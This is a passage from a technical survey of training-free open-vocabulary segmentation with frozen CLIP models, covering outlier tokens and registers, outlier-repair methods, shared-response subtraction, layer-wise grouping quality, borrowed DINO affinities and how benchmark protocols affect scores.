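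None of the proposed causes yet predicts whether a new model's map will score the object or the background higher. DeiT-S/16 and DeiT-B/16 give opposite results despite their common design, and in the synthetic experiments changing the random seed sometimes reversed the result. Comparing $S_{\text{obj}}$ with $S_{\text{bg}}$ on a few hundred outlined objects would settle the direction for a given model and readout. Different kinds of object should be tested separately, because the direction in DINOv2-L/14 differs between animals and other classes.

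## Outlier tokens and responses shared by every text

Patch-text maps often have bright spots in places unrelated to the text. Some come from outlier tokens, whose activations are abnormal before they are compared with any text. Others arise because the embeddings of different class names have much in common, so a patch that matches the common part scores high with all of them. This shared response can be removed by subtracting it from the scores, but repairing an outlier token requires changing the patch's vector.

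### High-norm tokens and trained registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied outlier tokens mainly in the largest DINOv2 model (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). About 2.4% of its patch tokens have a final norm (vector length) above 150, while most stay below 100. The outliers appear around the middle of the network, and only after about a third of training. They mostly occur in patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

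Darcet and colleagues studied what these tokens contain by training linear probes, simple models trained to predict one kind of information from a single token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on several networks, including OpenCLIP's Base model, in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers. The table gives position errors in patches. The two studies measured pixel errors on different scales.

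| Probe | DINOv2, ordinary | DINOv2, outlier | OpenCLIP, ordinary | OpenCLIP, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, % correct | 41.7 | 22.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Average position error | 0.79 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.4 | 25.2 | 573 | 984 |
| ImageNet class, % correct | 65.8 | 69.0 | 59.2 | 69.5 |

In both models, outliers describe their own pixels less accurately than ordinary tokens do, and the whole picture more accurately. The gap in classification accuracy can be much larger than on ImageNet. For aircraft types, DINOv2's outliers reach 79.1% and its ordinary tokens 17.1%. In OpenCLIP, the probe predicts the exact position slightly more often from outliers than from ordinary tokens, but its average error on outliers is worse than the 5.35 patches one gets by always guessing the centre. This could happen if outliers occur more often at certain positions,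 which the probe would then guess too often. Ordinary OpenCLIP tokens also predict the picture's class fairly well, so they differ from outliers in degree.

Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognise patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. The map value at such a position is then not evidence of what the image shows there. In a picture of a dog in front of a plain wall, for example, a wall patch whose token stores information about the whole picture may match "dog". In ViT-B/16, 2% of the tokens is about four of the 196 patches.

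Their remedy is to train the network with registers, extra learned tokens that the encoder discards at the end. With registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and a supervised classifier no longer produce high-norm patch tokens, but the benefit for OpenCLIP is small. Its score on a linear segmentation probe on ADE20K rises from 26.6 to 26.7 mIoU, and the share of VOC 2007 images in which a method that doesn't use text locates objects correctly falls from 38.8% to 37.1%. For DINOv2, the same object-finding score rises from 35.3% to 55.4%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) also reports gains of less than one point in image and video classification from adding registers to a large CLIP-style model. None of these tests compares patches with text, so they don't show how much registers would improve a patch-text map.

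### Registers added at inference

Trained registers are no help with a frozen model that lacks them. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add them afterwards. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons, where a neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer. The method has three steps:

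1. Find the outlier positions in a set of pictures, and select the ten neurons from the layers up to that point with the highest average activation there.
2. Add one extra token, consisting of zeros, to the input.
3. For each selected neuron, copy its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

The high norms then appear in the extra token instead of in the patches, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stays at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero without adding an extra token lowers accuracy by about 20%, so the network relies on having high-norm tokens somewhere.

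With the added register, the class token's attention locates the object better. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the mIoU of the attention map rises from 34.7 to 40.0, although pixel accuracy falls from 76.0% to 74.2%. OpenCLIP's scores in linear segmentation and object discovery barely change. In this model, outliers seem to distort the class token's attention more than they damage the features of other patches.

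Jiang and colleagues also moved outliers onto patches they chose. On about 1,000 photographs of objects with the name of a different object written on them, the writing misled OpenAI's CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over it (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the probes that outliers lose their local content, because a linear probe can miss information that the network still uses.

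The problem also affects newer models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found substantially more severe outliers in SigLIP2, an image-text model released without trained registers. Adding registers recursively at inference consistently reduced them.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, dispute that outliers store a summary of the image. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and found mostly texture and background in the outliers of DINOv2-small. Removing the five most active outlier features reduced the cosine similarity of the final patch representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for removing five register features.

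This is weak evidence about CLIP. Varma and colleagues analysed a single layer and selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, but both earlier studies found no real outliers in the small DINOv2, so these may be ordinary tokens with somewhat larger norms. Removing the five least active register features also caused a 47.05% drop, so the size of the drop depends little on what the removed features represent.

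### Three ways to repair outliers in frozen CLIP

Several segmentation methods replace outlier tokens with information from nearby patches. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, do this just before the last block. Their method, SC-CLIP, uses the Local Outlier Factor, which measures how isolated a vector is compared with the vectors most similar to it. SC-CLIP flags the ten most isolated patch tokens and replaces each with the average of its neighbours on the grid:

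$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{1}{|N_i \setminus A|}\sum_{j \in N_i \setminus A} x_j,$$

where $N_i$ contains the eight surrounding patches and $A$ is the set of flagged tokens. On five benchmarks, this raises the average from 36.7 to 37.9 mIoU. Repairing only one token gives 37.0, and repairing fifteen gives no more than ten. The replacement has to be local, since using the average of all normal tokens lowers the score to 36.1. The repaired value is a guess based on the surroundings and recovers nothing from the patch itself.

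RF-CLIP (Refocusing CLIP), the method in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, looks for large values in particular channels. The same few channels, including numbers 4, 162 and 474, have unusually large average values on three datasets. With $D$ as the set of these channels and $d$ as the total number of channels, a token is an outlier if

$$\max_{c \in D} \frac{x_{ic}}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}} > \frac{5}{d}.$$

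In ViT-B/16 the threshold is $5/768$, or five times the share each channel would have if all were equal. However, channel values can be negative, so the ratio isn't strictly a share. An ordinary token can exceed the threshold if its positive and negative values nearly cancel.

Replacing the detected tokens with local averages raises RF-CLIP's baseline from 32.9 to 34.0 mIoU on four benchmarks. Replacing ten random tokens the same way lowers it to 31.6. This control is useful because averaging also smooths the map, which might have improved the score regardless of which tokens were replaced.

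At every layer, the complete method averages the outliers' values in the large channels over their neighbours and removes 70% of the attention that other tokens give to outliers. If a patch gives outliers 60% of its attention, 42 percentage points go to other patches and 18 remain. RF-CLIP directs the freed attention to patches that a clustering step identifies as foreground. Together, these changes raise the average to 38.2, so most of the improvement comes from redistributing attention and activations.

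Jin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Purification Matters*, use a rule with no threshold. They flag patch $i$ if

$$a_{ii} < a_{0i},$$

meaning that the class token attends to the patch more than the patch attends to itself. Their method replaces flagged tokens with the average of their unflagged neighbours after each layer. The number of repairs can therefore vary between pictures. But the rule may also flag useful patches: if the class token gives a dog's head 5% of its attention and the head's own token gives itself 3%, the method will replace the head. High attention and high norm don't always coincide either. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that attract much attention without having large norms.

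All three methods report the effect of replacement on VOC21, each starting from a different version of CLIP with ViT-B/16.

| Method | Starting point | Before | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-CLIP | SCLIP attention, no residual or feed-forward layer | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| RF-CLIP | Key-key attention averaged over layers | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| Feature purification | ClearCLIP | 57.0 | 60.1 |

Feature purification raises the ADE20K score from 16.7 to 18.2, a small gain compared with those from changing the readout. Bai and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor segmentation to outliers, but in their tests changing the last block raises the VOC21 score from 20.8 to 58.2, and repairing the outliers then adds only 2.1 points. Self-self attention may already weaken the outliers' influence, so their total effect could be larger than this gain suggests.

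The studies report conflicting results on repairing earlier layers. When Bai and colleagues started the repair at block 11, the VOC21 score fell to 22.1, and when they started at block 9, it fell to 8.1. They argue that any change to earlier blocks disrupts the features that later blocks rely on. But the other two methods replace tokens throughout the network, and their results improve. SC-CLIP always replaces ten tokens, so it may overwrite useful ones in layers with fewer than ten outliers.

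The effect of suppressing outliers also depends on the method used. In another RF-CLIP experiment, averaging over neighbours raised the score from 32.1 to 34.2, while blocking all attention to the outliers lowered it to 1.4. This drop is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the network depends on high-norm tokens.

### Subtracting what all texts share

In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues examined spots that appear in the patch-text maps of many different texts. They encoded an empty string, which contains only the start and end markers, and computed its map. This map shows much the same spots as the maps for classes that are in the picture. Since the empty string names no class, they conclude that these spots come from features unrelated to any particular class.

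They also report that on Pascal Context, the maps for real classes are closer to the empty string's map than to a map of zeros. This comparison is less convincing than the example pictures, because two maps with values around 0.5 can be closer to each other than to zero even when their spots are in different places. Correlation between the maps would be a better measure. The empty string could also help explain inverted maps, by showing whether the background scores high for any text or only for the object's name.

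To remove the shared response, CLIP Surgery multiplies each patch vector with each text vector entry by entry, averages the products over classes, and subtracts this average before summing over channels. The class weights come from the image-level similarity:

$$s_c = \frac{\exp\big(2\cos(f(I), t_c)\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(2\cos(f(I), t_m)\big)}.$$

Because the last step is a plain sum over channels, the whole procedure simplifies to

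$$S_{ic} = M_i(t_c) - r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_m s_m M_i(t_m).$$

Here $M_i(t_c)$ is the original score of patch $i$ for class $c$, and $r_i$ is the patch's weighted mean score over all classes.

Suppose the classes are "dog" and "grass", with image-level cosines of 0.25 and 0.20. Their weights are then about 0.525 and 0.475. The picture has a dog patch, a grass patch and a wall patch that scores high with both texts.

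| Patch | Dog, before | Grass, before | Shared response | Dog, after | Grass, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.211 | 0.029 | −0.031 |
| Grass | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.199 | −0.029 | 0.031 |
| Wall | 0.310 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

Before the subtraction, the wall is the brightest patch in the "dog" map. Afterwards the dog patch is. But the wall patch is still labelled "dog" in a segmentation, because at any one patch the method subtracts the same number from every class:

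$$S_{ic} - S_{ic'} = \big(M_i(t_c) - r_i\big) - \big(M_i(t_{c'}) - r_i\big) = M_i(t_c) - M_i(t_{c'}).$$

Since $r_i$ differs between patches, the subtraction can change the order of patches within one class's map. It cannot change any other ordering, which is why CLIP Surgery omits it for segmentation.

The weights are meant to emphasise classes that are clearly present, but they do so only slightly. With a multiplier of 2, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 11% more weight. Varying the multiplier from 1 to 10 changed mSC on COCO by only 0.12 points, so an unweighted average would probably work almost as well.

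The result also depends on the list of classes. If every class is a breed of dog, much of the shared response is the response to dogs in general, and subtracting it makes the dog less visible in the map. With only one text, the average equals that text's score, so the map becomes zero everywhere. For single phrases, CLIP Surgery subtracts the response to the empty string instead.

On Pascal Context with ViT-B/16, the subtraction raises mSC from 31.2 to 34.3 and the heat maps' mIoU from 43.5 to 46.3. The same operation on the image embedding raises mean average precision from 47.1 to 52.6 in multi-label recognition, the task of listing everything in a picture.

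The recognition gain may instead come from removing competition between classes. According to Li and colleagues, the subtraction replaces CLIP's usual softmax over classes, which already ignores any amount added equally to all class scores. The softmax also makes classes compete, so a dog's probability falls when a cat is present too. The mSC result is therefore better evidence than the recognition gain for a shared response in the patches.

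### Whether the same patches cause both problems

An outlier token can produce a shared response if the text embeddings have similar values in the channels that dominate the token's vector. Ordinary patches can also produce one if they match something common to all the texts, such as the wording of the prompt template.

The segmentation results show that outliers do more than add the same response to every text. Subtracting the same amount from every class score at a patch leaves mIoU unchanged, but repairing outliers raises it. The repair must therefore change which class scores highest at some patches, either at the outliers or at patches that received information from them.

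A simple test of overlap would be to mark the tokens with the largest norms and check whether they coincide with the brightest patches in the empty string's map. Shifting the picture would give further evidence. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of each picture, offset by one patch in both directions, so that in CLIP's ViT-B/16 the crops share a 13 by 13 grid of patches with identical pixels. They then measured how far the class token's attention moved between the crops, separately for outliers and other tokens.

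Over 1,000 pictures, attention to outliers moved an average of 5.4 patches, and attention to other tokens moved 2.5. Two random positions on this grid are about 6.8 patches apart, so the outliers often moved a long way even though the pixels in the shared patches had not changed. The comparison with other tokens is somewhat unfair, because attention concentrated on a few tokens moves farther when one of them changes. But if outliers depended only on the content of their patches, they would have moved almost no distance.

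The same shift would help to distinguish the two causes in the empty string's map. A spot that stays on the same part of a wall probably depends on what is there, while one that jumps elsewhere is more likely to come from an outlier. Adding a register at inference would test the cause directly. Spots that disappear when the high norms move to the extra token depend on outliers, and those that remain must have another source.

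## Whether patch features hold local information

Outlier tokens lose the content of their own patch, but they are only a few of ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens. For the others, the frozen methods suggest a simple argument:

1. The methods train no parameters.
2. Their maps separate objects from their surroundings far better than chance.
3. The frozen features must therefore have held the information about where the objects are.

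The maps support the claim that late tokens hold local content in a form that a simple, fixed readout can match with words. The weaker claim, that patch features hold local information in some form, is trivial because the pixels already contain all the photograph's information about where its objects are. In ViT-B/16, a patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values and its token has 768 numbers, so the first linear map need not lose any of that information. The evidence is stronger when the readout is simpler, because a method that adds a second large network might find a dog without much help from CLIP, while MaskCLIP's readout is too simple to find one by itself.

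The first premise also needs a qualification, because some methods choose their settings using annotated pictures. For LHT-CLIP, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu used such pictures to select ten of ViT-B/16's 144 attention heads, among other settings. The choice of heads takes only about 50 bits to specify and is the same for every photograph, so it can't encode where a dog is in a new one. Tuning may raise the scores a little, but it can't explain the localisation maps.

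### Three meanings of "local"

Suppose a picture consists of four patches, two on a dog and two on grass. Its features could be local in three senses:

- **Local content:** each token describes what is at its own patch.
- **Grouping:** tokens on the same object resemble each other more than they resemble tokens elsewhere.
- **Decodable position:** a probe can tell from a token alone where its patch lies on the grid.

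None of these guarantees the others. If the dog and grass tokens swapped content, the grouping would be perfect but every label would be wrong. If tokens encoded only fine texture, their content would be local, but the tokens for the dog's nose and tail might look unrelated. A token could also store its grid coordinates alongside a summary of the whole scene, so its position would be decodable even though its map would be useless.

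Being able to decode a patch's position from its token matters least for a map, because we already know which patch each token belongs to. CLIP also adds a position vector to every patch at the input, so finding position in later layers shows only that the network has kept it. OpenCLIP's Base model seems to discard much of it. In the probes by Baxevanakis and colleagues, predicting a patch's position from the model's ordinary tokens was not much more accurate than always guessing the centre. An encoder of the same size still gives useful maps, so useful maps don't require precise position information in the tokens.

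### The methods side by side

The table compares methods that use only CLIP's own weights. LHT-CLIP appears as an addition to ClearCLIP. *Unveiling the Knowledge of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last method, CLIPSeg, which takes its affinity from an earlier layer. The scores are mIoU averaged over VOC20, Context59, COCO-Stuff, Cityscapes and ADE20K, except in the middle column, which leaves out VOC20.

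| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 without VOC20 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 12.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 37.1 | 26.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| NACLIP | 38.2 | 27.9 | 36.2 |
| TraceCLIP | 39.8 | 28.9 | 39.0 |
| ClearCLIP with LHT-CLIP | 41.5 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| CLIPSeg | 40.7 | 30.1 | 43.4 |

VOC20, which is a weak test of localisation, supplies 43% of ClearCLIP's total. Without it, all the scores are lower, but ClearCLIP scores five times as high as the unmodified map rather than three times.

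The ViT-L/14 column is the best reason not to judge features by one readout. The larger encoder scores less than half as much as the smaller one with the plain readout, but almost three points more with CLIPSeg. The encoder's weights are the same throughout the column, so each score is only a lower bound on the local information in its features.

### What the benchmarks supply

Every method receives the list of possible classes, and scores drop sharply when that list is longer. With ViT-B/16 and a step that refines the mask edges, CLIPSeg scores 39.7 on Pascal Context's 59 most common classes but 11.5 on the full list of 459. On ADE20K, it scores 19.7 with 150 classes and 6.9 with 847. The longer lists contain many rare and similar classes, which are harder to tell apart. The image features don't change with the list, so these drops don't measure how local the features are. A high score on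 a short list is also partly due to the easier choice.

The wording of the class names also affects scores. SCLIP's published results use several alternative names for some classes. When Lan and colleagues reran SCLIP in their standard setting without these names, its VOC21 score fell from 59.1 to 51.4.

In *CLIPer*, Sun, Cao and colleagues separated recognition from localisation by using each class's highest score anywhere in the segmentation map to predict whether the class is in the picture. On Pascal VOC with ViT-L/14, these predictions have a mean average precision of 87.3 for MaskCLIP and 91.7 for ClearCLIP, while the methods' mIoU is 23.3 and 46.1. The two methods therefore rank pictures by class almost equally well, and ClearCLIP's advantage in mIoU comes mostly from the map itself. Some of it comes from suppressing absent classes, because the share of predicted classes that are really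 in the picture rises from 56% to 86%.

Sun and colleagues also tested their method, CLIPer, when it was told which classes each picture contained. It scored 47.3 on COCO's training pictures with this help, while its ViT-L/14 version scored 43.3 on the validation pictures without it. The pictures differ, but the small gap suggests that outlining objects incorrectly causes more of the remaining error than choosing the wrong class.

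### How much the protocol changes a score

Published scores for MaskCLIP with ViT-B/16 on COCO-Stuff include 12.5 from Zhou, Loy and Dai, 15.3 from Li and colleagues, 14.7 from Wysoczańska and colleagues, and 16.4 in ClearCLIP's comparison. On VOC20, Wysoczańska and colleagues report 53.7 and ClearCLIP reports 74.9, a difference of 21 points for nominally the same method. Different readouts under the same name may explain part of the gap, along with differences in image size, windows and prompts.

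*Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) shows the effect of the protocol more cleanly, because it runs one method in the settings of three earlier papers. The average over eight benchmarks is 41.9 with 448-pixel windows and no alternative class names, 42.9 with 336-pixel windows and alternative names for the background, and 44.0 with 224-pixel windows and alternative names more generally. On Cityscapes, the score rises from 33.5 to 40.8. The 2.1-point spread in the average is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring methods from SCLIP down in the ViT-B/16 column above. Liu and colleagues compiled most of that column for TraceCLIP and copied the baseline scores from earlier papers, so it also mixes protocols.

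Copying scores also introduces errors. The main ViT-B/16 comparison by Zhou, Jiang and Zhu lists identical scores for CLIP Surgery and GroupViT, an unrelated trained model, on seven of eight benchmarks. The large differences in this literature, such as the one between the unmodified map and MaskCLIP, remain under every change of protocol.

### Locality from sliding windows

Most of these methods process large images in overlapping windows. A token can't contain information from outside its window, so the windows provide some locality that doesn't depend on CLIP's features.

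A network with no local information inside a window could still produce a coarse map when scores from overlapping windows are averaged. For example, six windows of 224 by 224 pixels, moved in steps of 112, cover an image of 336 by 448 pixels. If every token held only a summary of its window, all patches in a window would get the same scores. The averaged map could still have 12 regions with different scores, each 112 pixels square, because a different combination of windows covers each one.

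Most of the localisation happens inside the encoder and doesn't depend on splitting the picture into windows. Sun and colleagues tested CLIPer both with windows and with the whole picture fed to the encoder at once. Over eight benchmarks, windows raise its average only from 44.4 to 45.3 with ViT-B/16 and from 47.3 to 48.6 with ViT-L/14. These scores include a refinement step that uses Stable Diffusion, which might compensate for weaker CLIP maps. But without that step or windows, CLIPer still scores 60.1 and 61.2 on VOC21 with the two encoders, while ClearCLIP scores 51.8 and 46.1 with windows.

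Windows also cause errors. *Looking Beyond the Window* found that adjacent windows often give different labels to neighbouring pixels of the same class, which leaves a visible grid in the map. Letting patches attend across all windows raised ClearCLIP's average from 38.1 to 39.3 and SCLIP's from 38.2 to 39.8. A patch's label evidently depends on what else is in its window, so its content is not strictly local.

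### Borrowing the grouping from another model

A map's labels and its grouping of patches can come from different networks. In the attention output $W_o\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, the values $v_j$ determine which words a patch can match, and the affinity $a_{ij}$ determines which patches share their values. If the values come from CLIP and the affinity comes from a model trained without text, any correct label has to come from CLIP. The improvement over a map that uses CLIP's own affinity then indicates how far CLIP's grouping falls short.

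Wysoczańska and colleagues did this with DINO in CLIP-DINOiser. Let $F_i$ be MaskCLIP's feature for patch $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of two patches in DINO, set to zero when it is below 0.2. The new feature is the weighted average

$$F_i^{+} = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij}F_j}{\sum_j A_{ij}}.$$

They also tested CLIP's keys as a source of the weights. In a third version, they trained a single 3 by 3 convolutional layer on 1,000 unlabelled ImageNet images to predict DINO's similarities from CLIP's tokens at layer 10. All the scores below are for a frozen OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

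| Source of the affinity | VOC21 | VOC20 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MaskCLIP) | 32.9 | 61.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| CLIP's keys | 39.2 | 73.2 | 23.0 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| DINO | 53.7 | 79.1 | 35.5 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| Layer trained on CLIP's tokens | 54.0 | 80.9 | 35.9 | 24.6 | 20.0 |

DINO's grouping improves results on every benchmark, by 6 to 21 points. The trained layer does just as well, even though its only input at inference is CLIP's tokens. CLIP's keys help on VOC but make the map worse on the three benchmarks with more classes. CLIP's tokens apparently contain the information needed for good grouping, but plain similarity between keys doesn't recover it.

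The trained layer is effectively a probe, and probes can learn things that the features barely contain. This layer has about 1.8 million weights and could learn partly from position, since neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. Training the same layer on tokens from an untrained encoder would show how much it gains from position. But position can hardly explain a match with DINO on five benchmarks, because NACLIP's preference for nearby patches gives a much smaller gain when used without similarity.

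Wysoczańska and colleagues trained a second, simpler probe to predict whether a patch belongs to a foreground object. They trained it to match the output of FOUND, an object-finding method built on DINO. The probe applies the same linear weights to each token separately, so it can't compare neighbouring tokens. Replacing DINO and FOUND with the two probes left the VOC21 score at 62.1 and raised the COCO-Object score from 34.1 to 34.8. A single CLIP token therefore contains enough information to tell foreground from background, although that information may come from other patches.

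### Excluding dissimilar patches

In Lan, Chen and colleagues' *ProxyCLIP* (2024), the outside model's affinity replaces the attention weights in CLIP's last block. With $s_{ij}$ as the cosine similarity of two patches in the outside model and $\bar{s}$ as the average over all pairs, the method computes

$$A_{ij} = \gamma\,(s_{ij} - \beta\,\bar{s}), \qquad \beta = 1.2,\ \gamma = 3,$$

excludes every pair with a negative $A_{ij}$, and applies a softmax to the rest. Subtracting the average makes different models comparable. The median similarity between patches is 0.22 in DINO and 0.57 in SAM, so a fixed threshold would treat the two very differently.

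The exclusion is essential. Suppose an object covers 10% of the patches, and its patches have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.1 with the background. With an ordinary softmax over these similarities, only 18% of the attention from the object's patches goes to the object, because there are so many background patches. If the average similarity in the picture is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.24, which excludes the background, so all of that attention goes to the object.

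In the ablation, using plain softmax weights from DINO gives an average of 25.0 mIoU over eight benchmarks, below MaskCLIP's 27.9. Subtracting the average similarity and rescaling raises this to 29.5, and excluding dissimilar pairs raises it to 42.3. Even good similarities are therefore of little use if the many weak ones outweigh the strong ones.

Lan and colleagues compared several sources of affinity while taking the values from CLIP's ViT-B/16. SAM, DINO, DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion score similarly despite very different training, with averages of 40.8 for SAM, 41.1 for DINO and DINOv2, and 41.8 for Stable Diffusion. MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, averages only 36.7. A version of DINO with 8-pixel patches reaches 42.3, probably because of its finer grid. Taking the values from OpenCLIP's much larger ViT-H/14 instead adds about two points for most sources. So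 once the grouping is reasonably good, better labels help more than a different grouping model of the same kind. Better grouping can still help somewhat, as in *Looking Beyond the Window*, where ProxyCLIP averages 40.7 on three benchmarks with DINOv2 and 42.6 with the newer DINOv3.

Whether CLIP groups patches as well as DINO does depends on which CLIP layer is used. Over the five benchmarks without a background class, ProxyCLIP, which uses DINO's grouping, averages 40.8 with ViT-B/16 and 41.8 with ViT-L/14. ClearCLIP, which uses the queries from CLIP's last layer, is three points behind on the smaller encoder and seven on the larger. CLIPSeg, which also uses only CLIP but draws on its middle layers, scores 40.7 and 43.4. Allowing for different protocols, CLIP's middle layers group patches about as well as DINO does.

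### Where in the network the grouping is best

Grouping is best in CLIP's middle layers and gets worse towards the end, but the match with text improves almost throughout the network, with little gain in the last few layers. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu measured that match by passing each layer's tokens through the value and output weights of the last block and counting correct labels.

The text measure probably underrates the earlier layers. CLIP's last block was trained on the output of the layer just before it, so a token from an earlier layer may score poorly because its format is wrong for that block, even if it holds local information.

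The area under the curve (AUC) here is the probability that a random pair of patches from the same class is more similar than a random pair from different classes, so 0.5 is chance. Just before the last block, the AUC on four datasets is 0.72 to 0.76 for ViT-B/16 and 0.64 to 0.71 for ViT-L/14. LHT-CLIP's changes to the inference computation raise it to about 0.82 or 0.83 for ViT-B/16 and 0.81 to 0.85 for ViT-L/14. Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore arises in its late layers, and changing the computation there can undo it without changing any weights.

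The best individual heads are also in the middle layers. The ten that LHT-CLIP selects in ViT-B/16 are all in layers 4 to 9, and the 30 it selects in ViT-L/14 are in layers 2 to 16 of 24. The method averages the selected heads' outputs, computes the similarity between patches and uses it to smooth the tokens entering the last block. On four benchmarks with ViT-L/14, this raises the score from 25.0 to 28.5, and a single head reaches 27.5. With ViT-B/16, the baseline scores 27.5, all of layer 8 gives 28.0 and the ten heads give 28.4. The heads specialise to some degree, but choosing the right depth accounts for more than half of the gain in ViT-B/16.

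Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight models they examined, which were Base and Large versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. In the Large models, the keys group patches best at about layers 8 and 9. They then changed only the affinity in the last block. The table gives average mIoU over ADE20K, Cityscapes, Context59 and COCO-Stuff.

| Source of the affinity | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
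|---|---|---|
| Last layer, query-key | 13.6 | 16.7 |
| Last layer, key-key | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Middle layer, key-key | 29.6 | 32.6 |
| Middle layer, key-key with indirect links | 30.1 | 32.9 |

Indirect links connect two patches that are similar to the same other patches. Adding these links improves results by less than a point, while moving the comparison to a middle layer improves them by five or six points.

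Wang and colleagues had found that borrowing query-key weights from block 7 gives poor maps, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the explanation may be that CLIPSeg compares keys with keys, so it uses the middle layer's features without its query-key weights. But CLIPer does use query-key weights. It averages the attention maps of all layers before the last:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} A^{(n)}.$$

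On VOC21, this average scores 58.6, and value-value attention in the last layer scores 51.2. CLIPer leaves out the last residual connection and feed-forward layer, which could explain part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result. The average also includes the earliest layers, whose attention gave much better maps than block 7's in their tests.

Tokens from earlier layers also hold content that matches words. Sun and colleagues pass the tokens of every layer through the edited last block and average the resulting maps, which raises the VOC21 score from 58.6 to 61.2. When each patch attends only to itself, the score rises by a similar amount, from 40.1 to 43.3, so the gain doesn't depend on better grouping.

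### Late layers mix in the dominant object

CLIPSeg's analysis also provides evidence that patch features are not fully local. In the example pictures, some patches away from a horse have last-layer values that match "horse" best. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that attention in the late layers spreads the dominant object's content across the picture.

To test this, they recomputed the output of a late layer without its attention step and applied the last layer's value matrix $W_v$:

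$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i), \qquad \tilde{v}_i = W_v\,\tilde{x}_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the token entering the late layer. Without attention, that layer can't add information from other patches, although earlier layers already have. The new values group patches better than the original ones and reduce the spread of "horse" in the examples, but they match text less well. The match with text drops sharply in most of the models when the fourth-to-last layer is recomputed.

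Combining the recomputed values of two late layers with the original ones raises CLIPSeg's five-benchmark average from 39.8 to 40.7 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, and from 41.8 to 43.3 for a Large MetaCLIP model. Mixing therefore seems to occur but to have a limited effect on segmentation. If the dominant object had replaced the local content of most patches, the average with the original values couldn't have reached 39.8.

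A more drastic test is to skip late layers. The developers of the Perception Encoder, a 2025 image-text model, recommend taking features for segmentation from an earlier layer instead of the output. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu tried a similar shortcut on CLIP's ViT-L/14, feeding the output of layer 19 straight into layer 24. Combined with their outlier repair and selected heads, the shortcut averages 40.8 over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.9 for ClearCLIP and 42.7 for the full LHT-CLIP. The skipped layers are not necessary for a good map, but they do contribute something, since weakening their effect works better than removing them.

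### Comparison with models trained for segmentation

If CLIP's patch features lacked local information, models trained specifically to align regions with words should do much better than edited versions of CLIP. But two older models trained on captions score lower than ClearCLIP, which averages 37.5 over the five benchmarks. GroupViT, which learns to merge patches into regions, averages 27.7, and TCL, which learns to match selected regions with text, averages 33.1. The comparison doesn't show that such training is useless, because GroupViT has a smaller encoder and TCL's additional training used about 15 million image-caption pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million.

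Evidence from pixel-level annotations is mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared CLIPSeg with OVSeg and DeOP, two methods trained on masks for 156 COCO-Stuff classes.

| Method | Training masks | ADE20K, 847 classes | Pascal Context, 459 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVSeg | 156 classes | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| DeOP | 156 classes | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| CLIPSeg | none | 6.9 | 11.5 |

CLIPSeg's scores include the edge refinement, which may give it a small advantage. Even so, training on masks for 156 classes brings no clear benefit on these much longer class lists, where naming the region is a large part of the difficulty. Annotations help a great deal on classes a network has seen in training. The fully supervised network in Zhou, Loy and Dai's comparison reaches 39.9 on COCO-Stuff, while the CLIP-only methods above stay below 29.

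SigLIP shows that a readout can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch features. Its encoder ends in an attention pooling layer instead of CLIP's linear projection. The unmodified model averages 22.1 over the five benchmarks, well above unmodified CLIP, but applying ClearCLIP's changes to its last block lowers the average to 2.3. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu attribute the drop to the pooling layer receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on. When they left the last block unchanged and applied LHT-CLIP to the earlier layers, using the settings they had chosen for CLIP, the average rose to 26.9.

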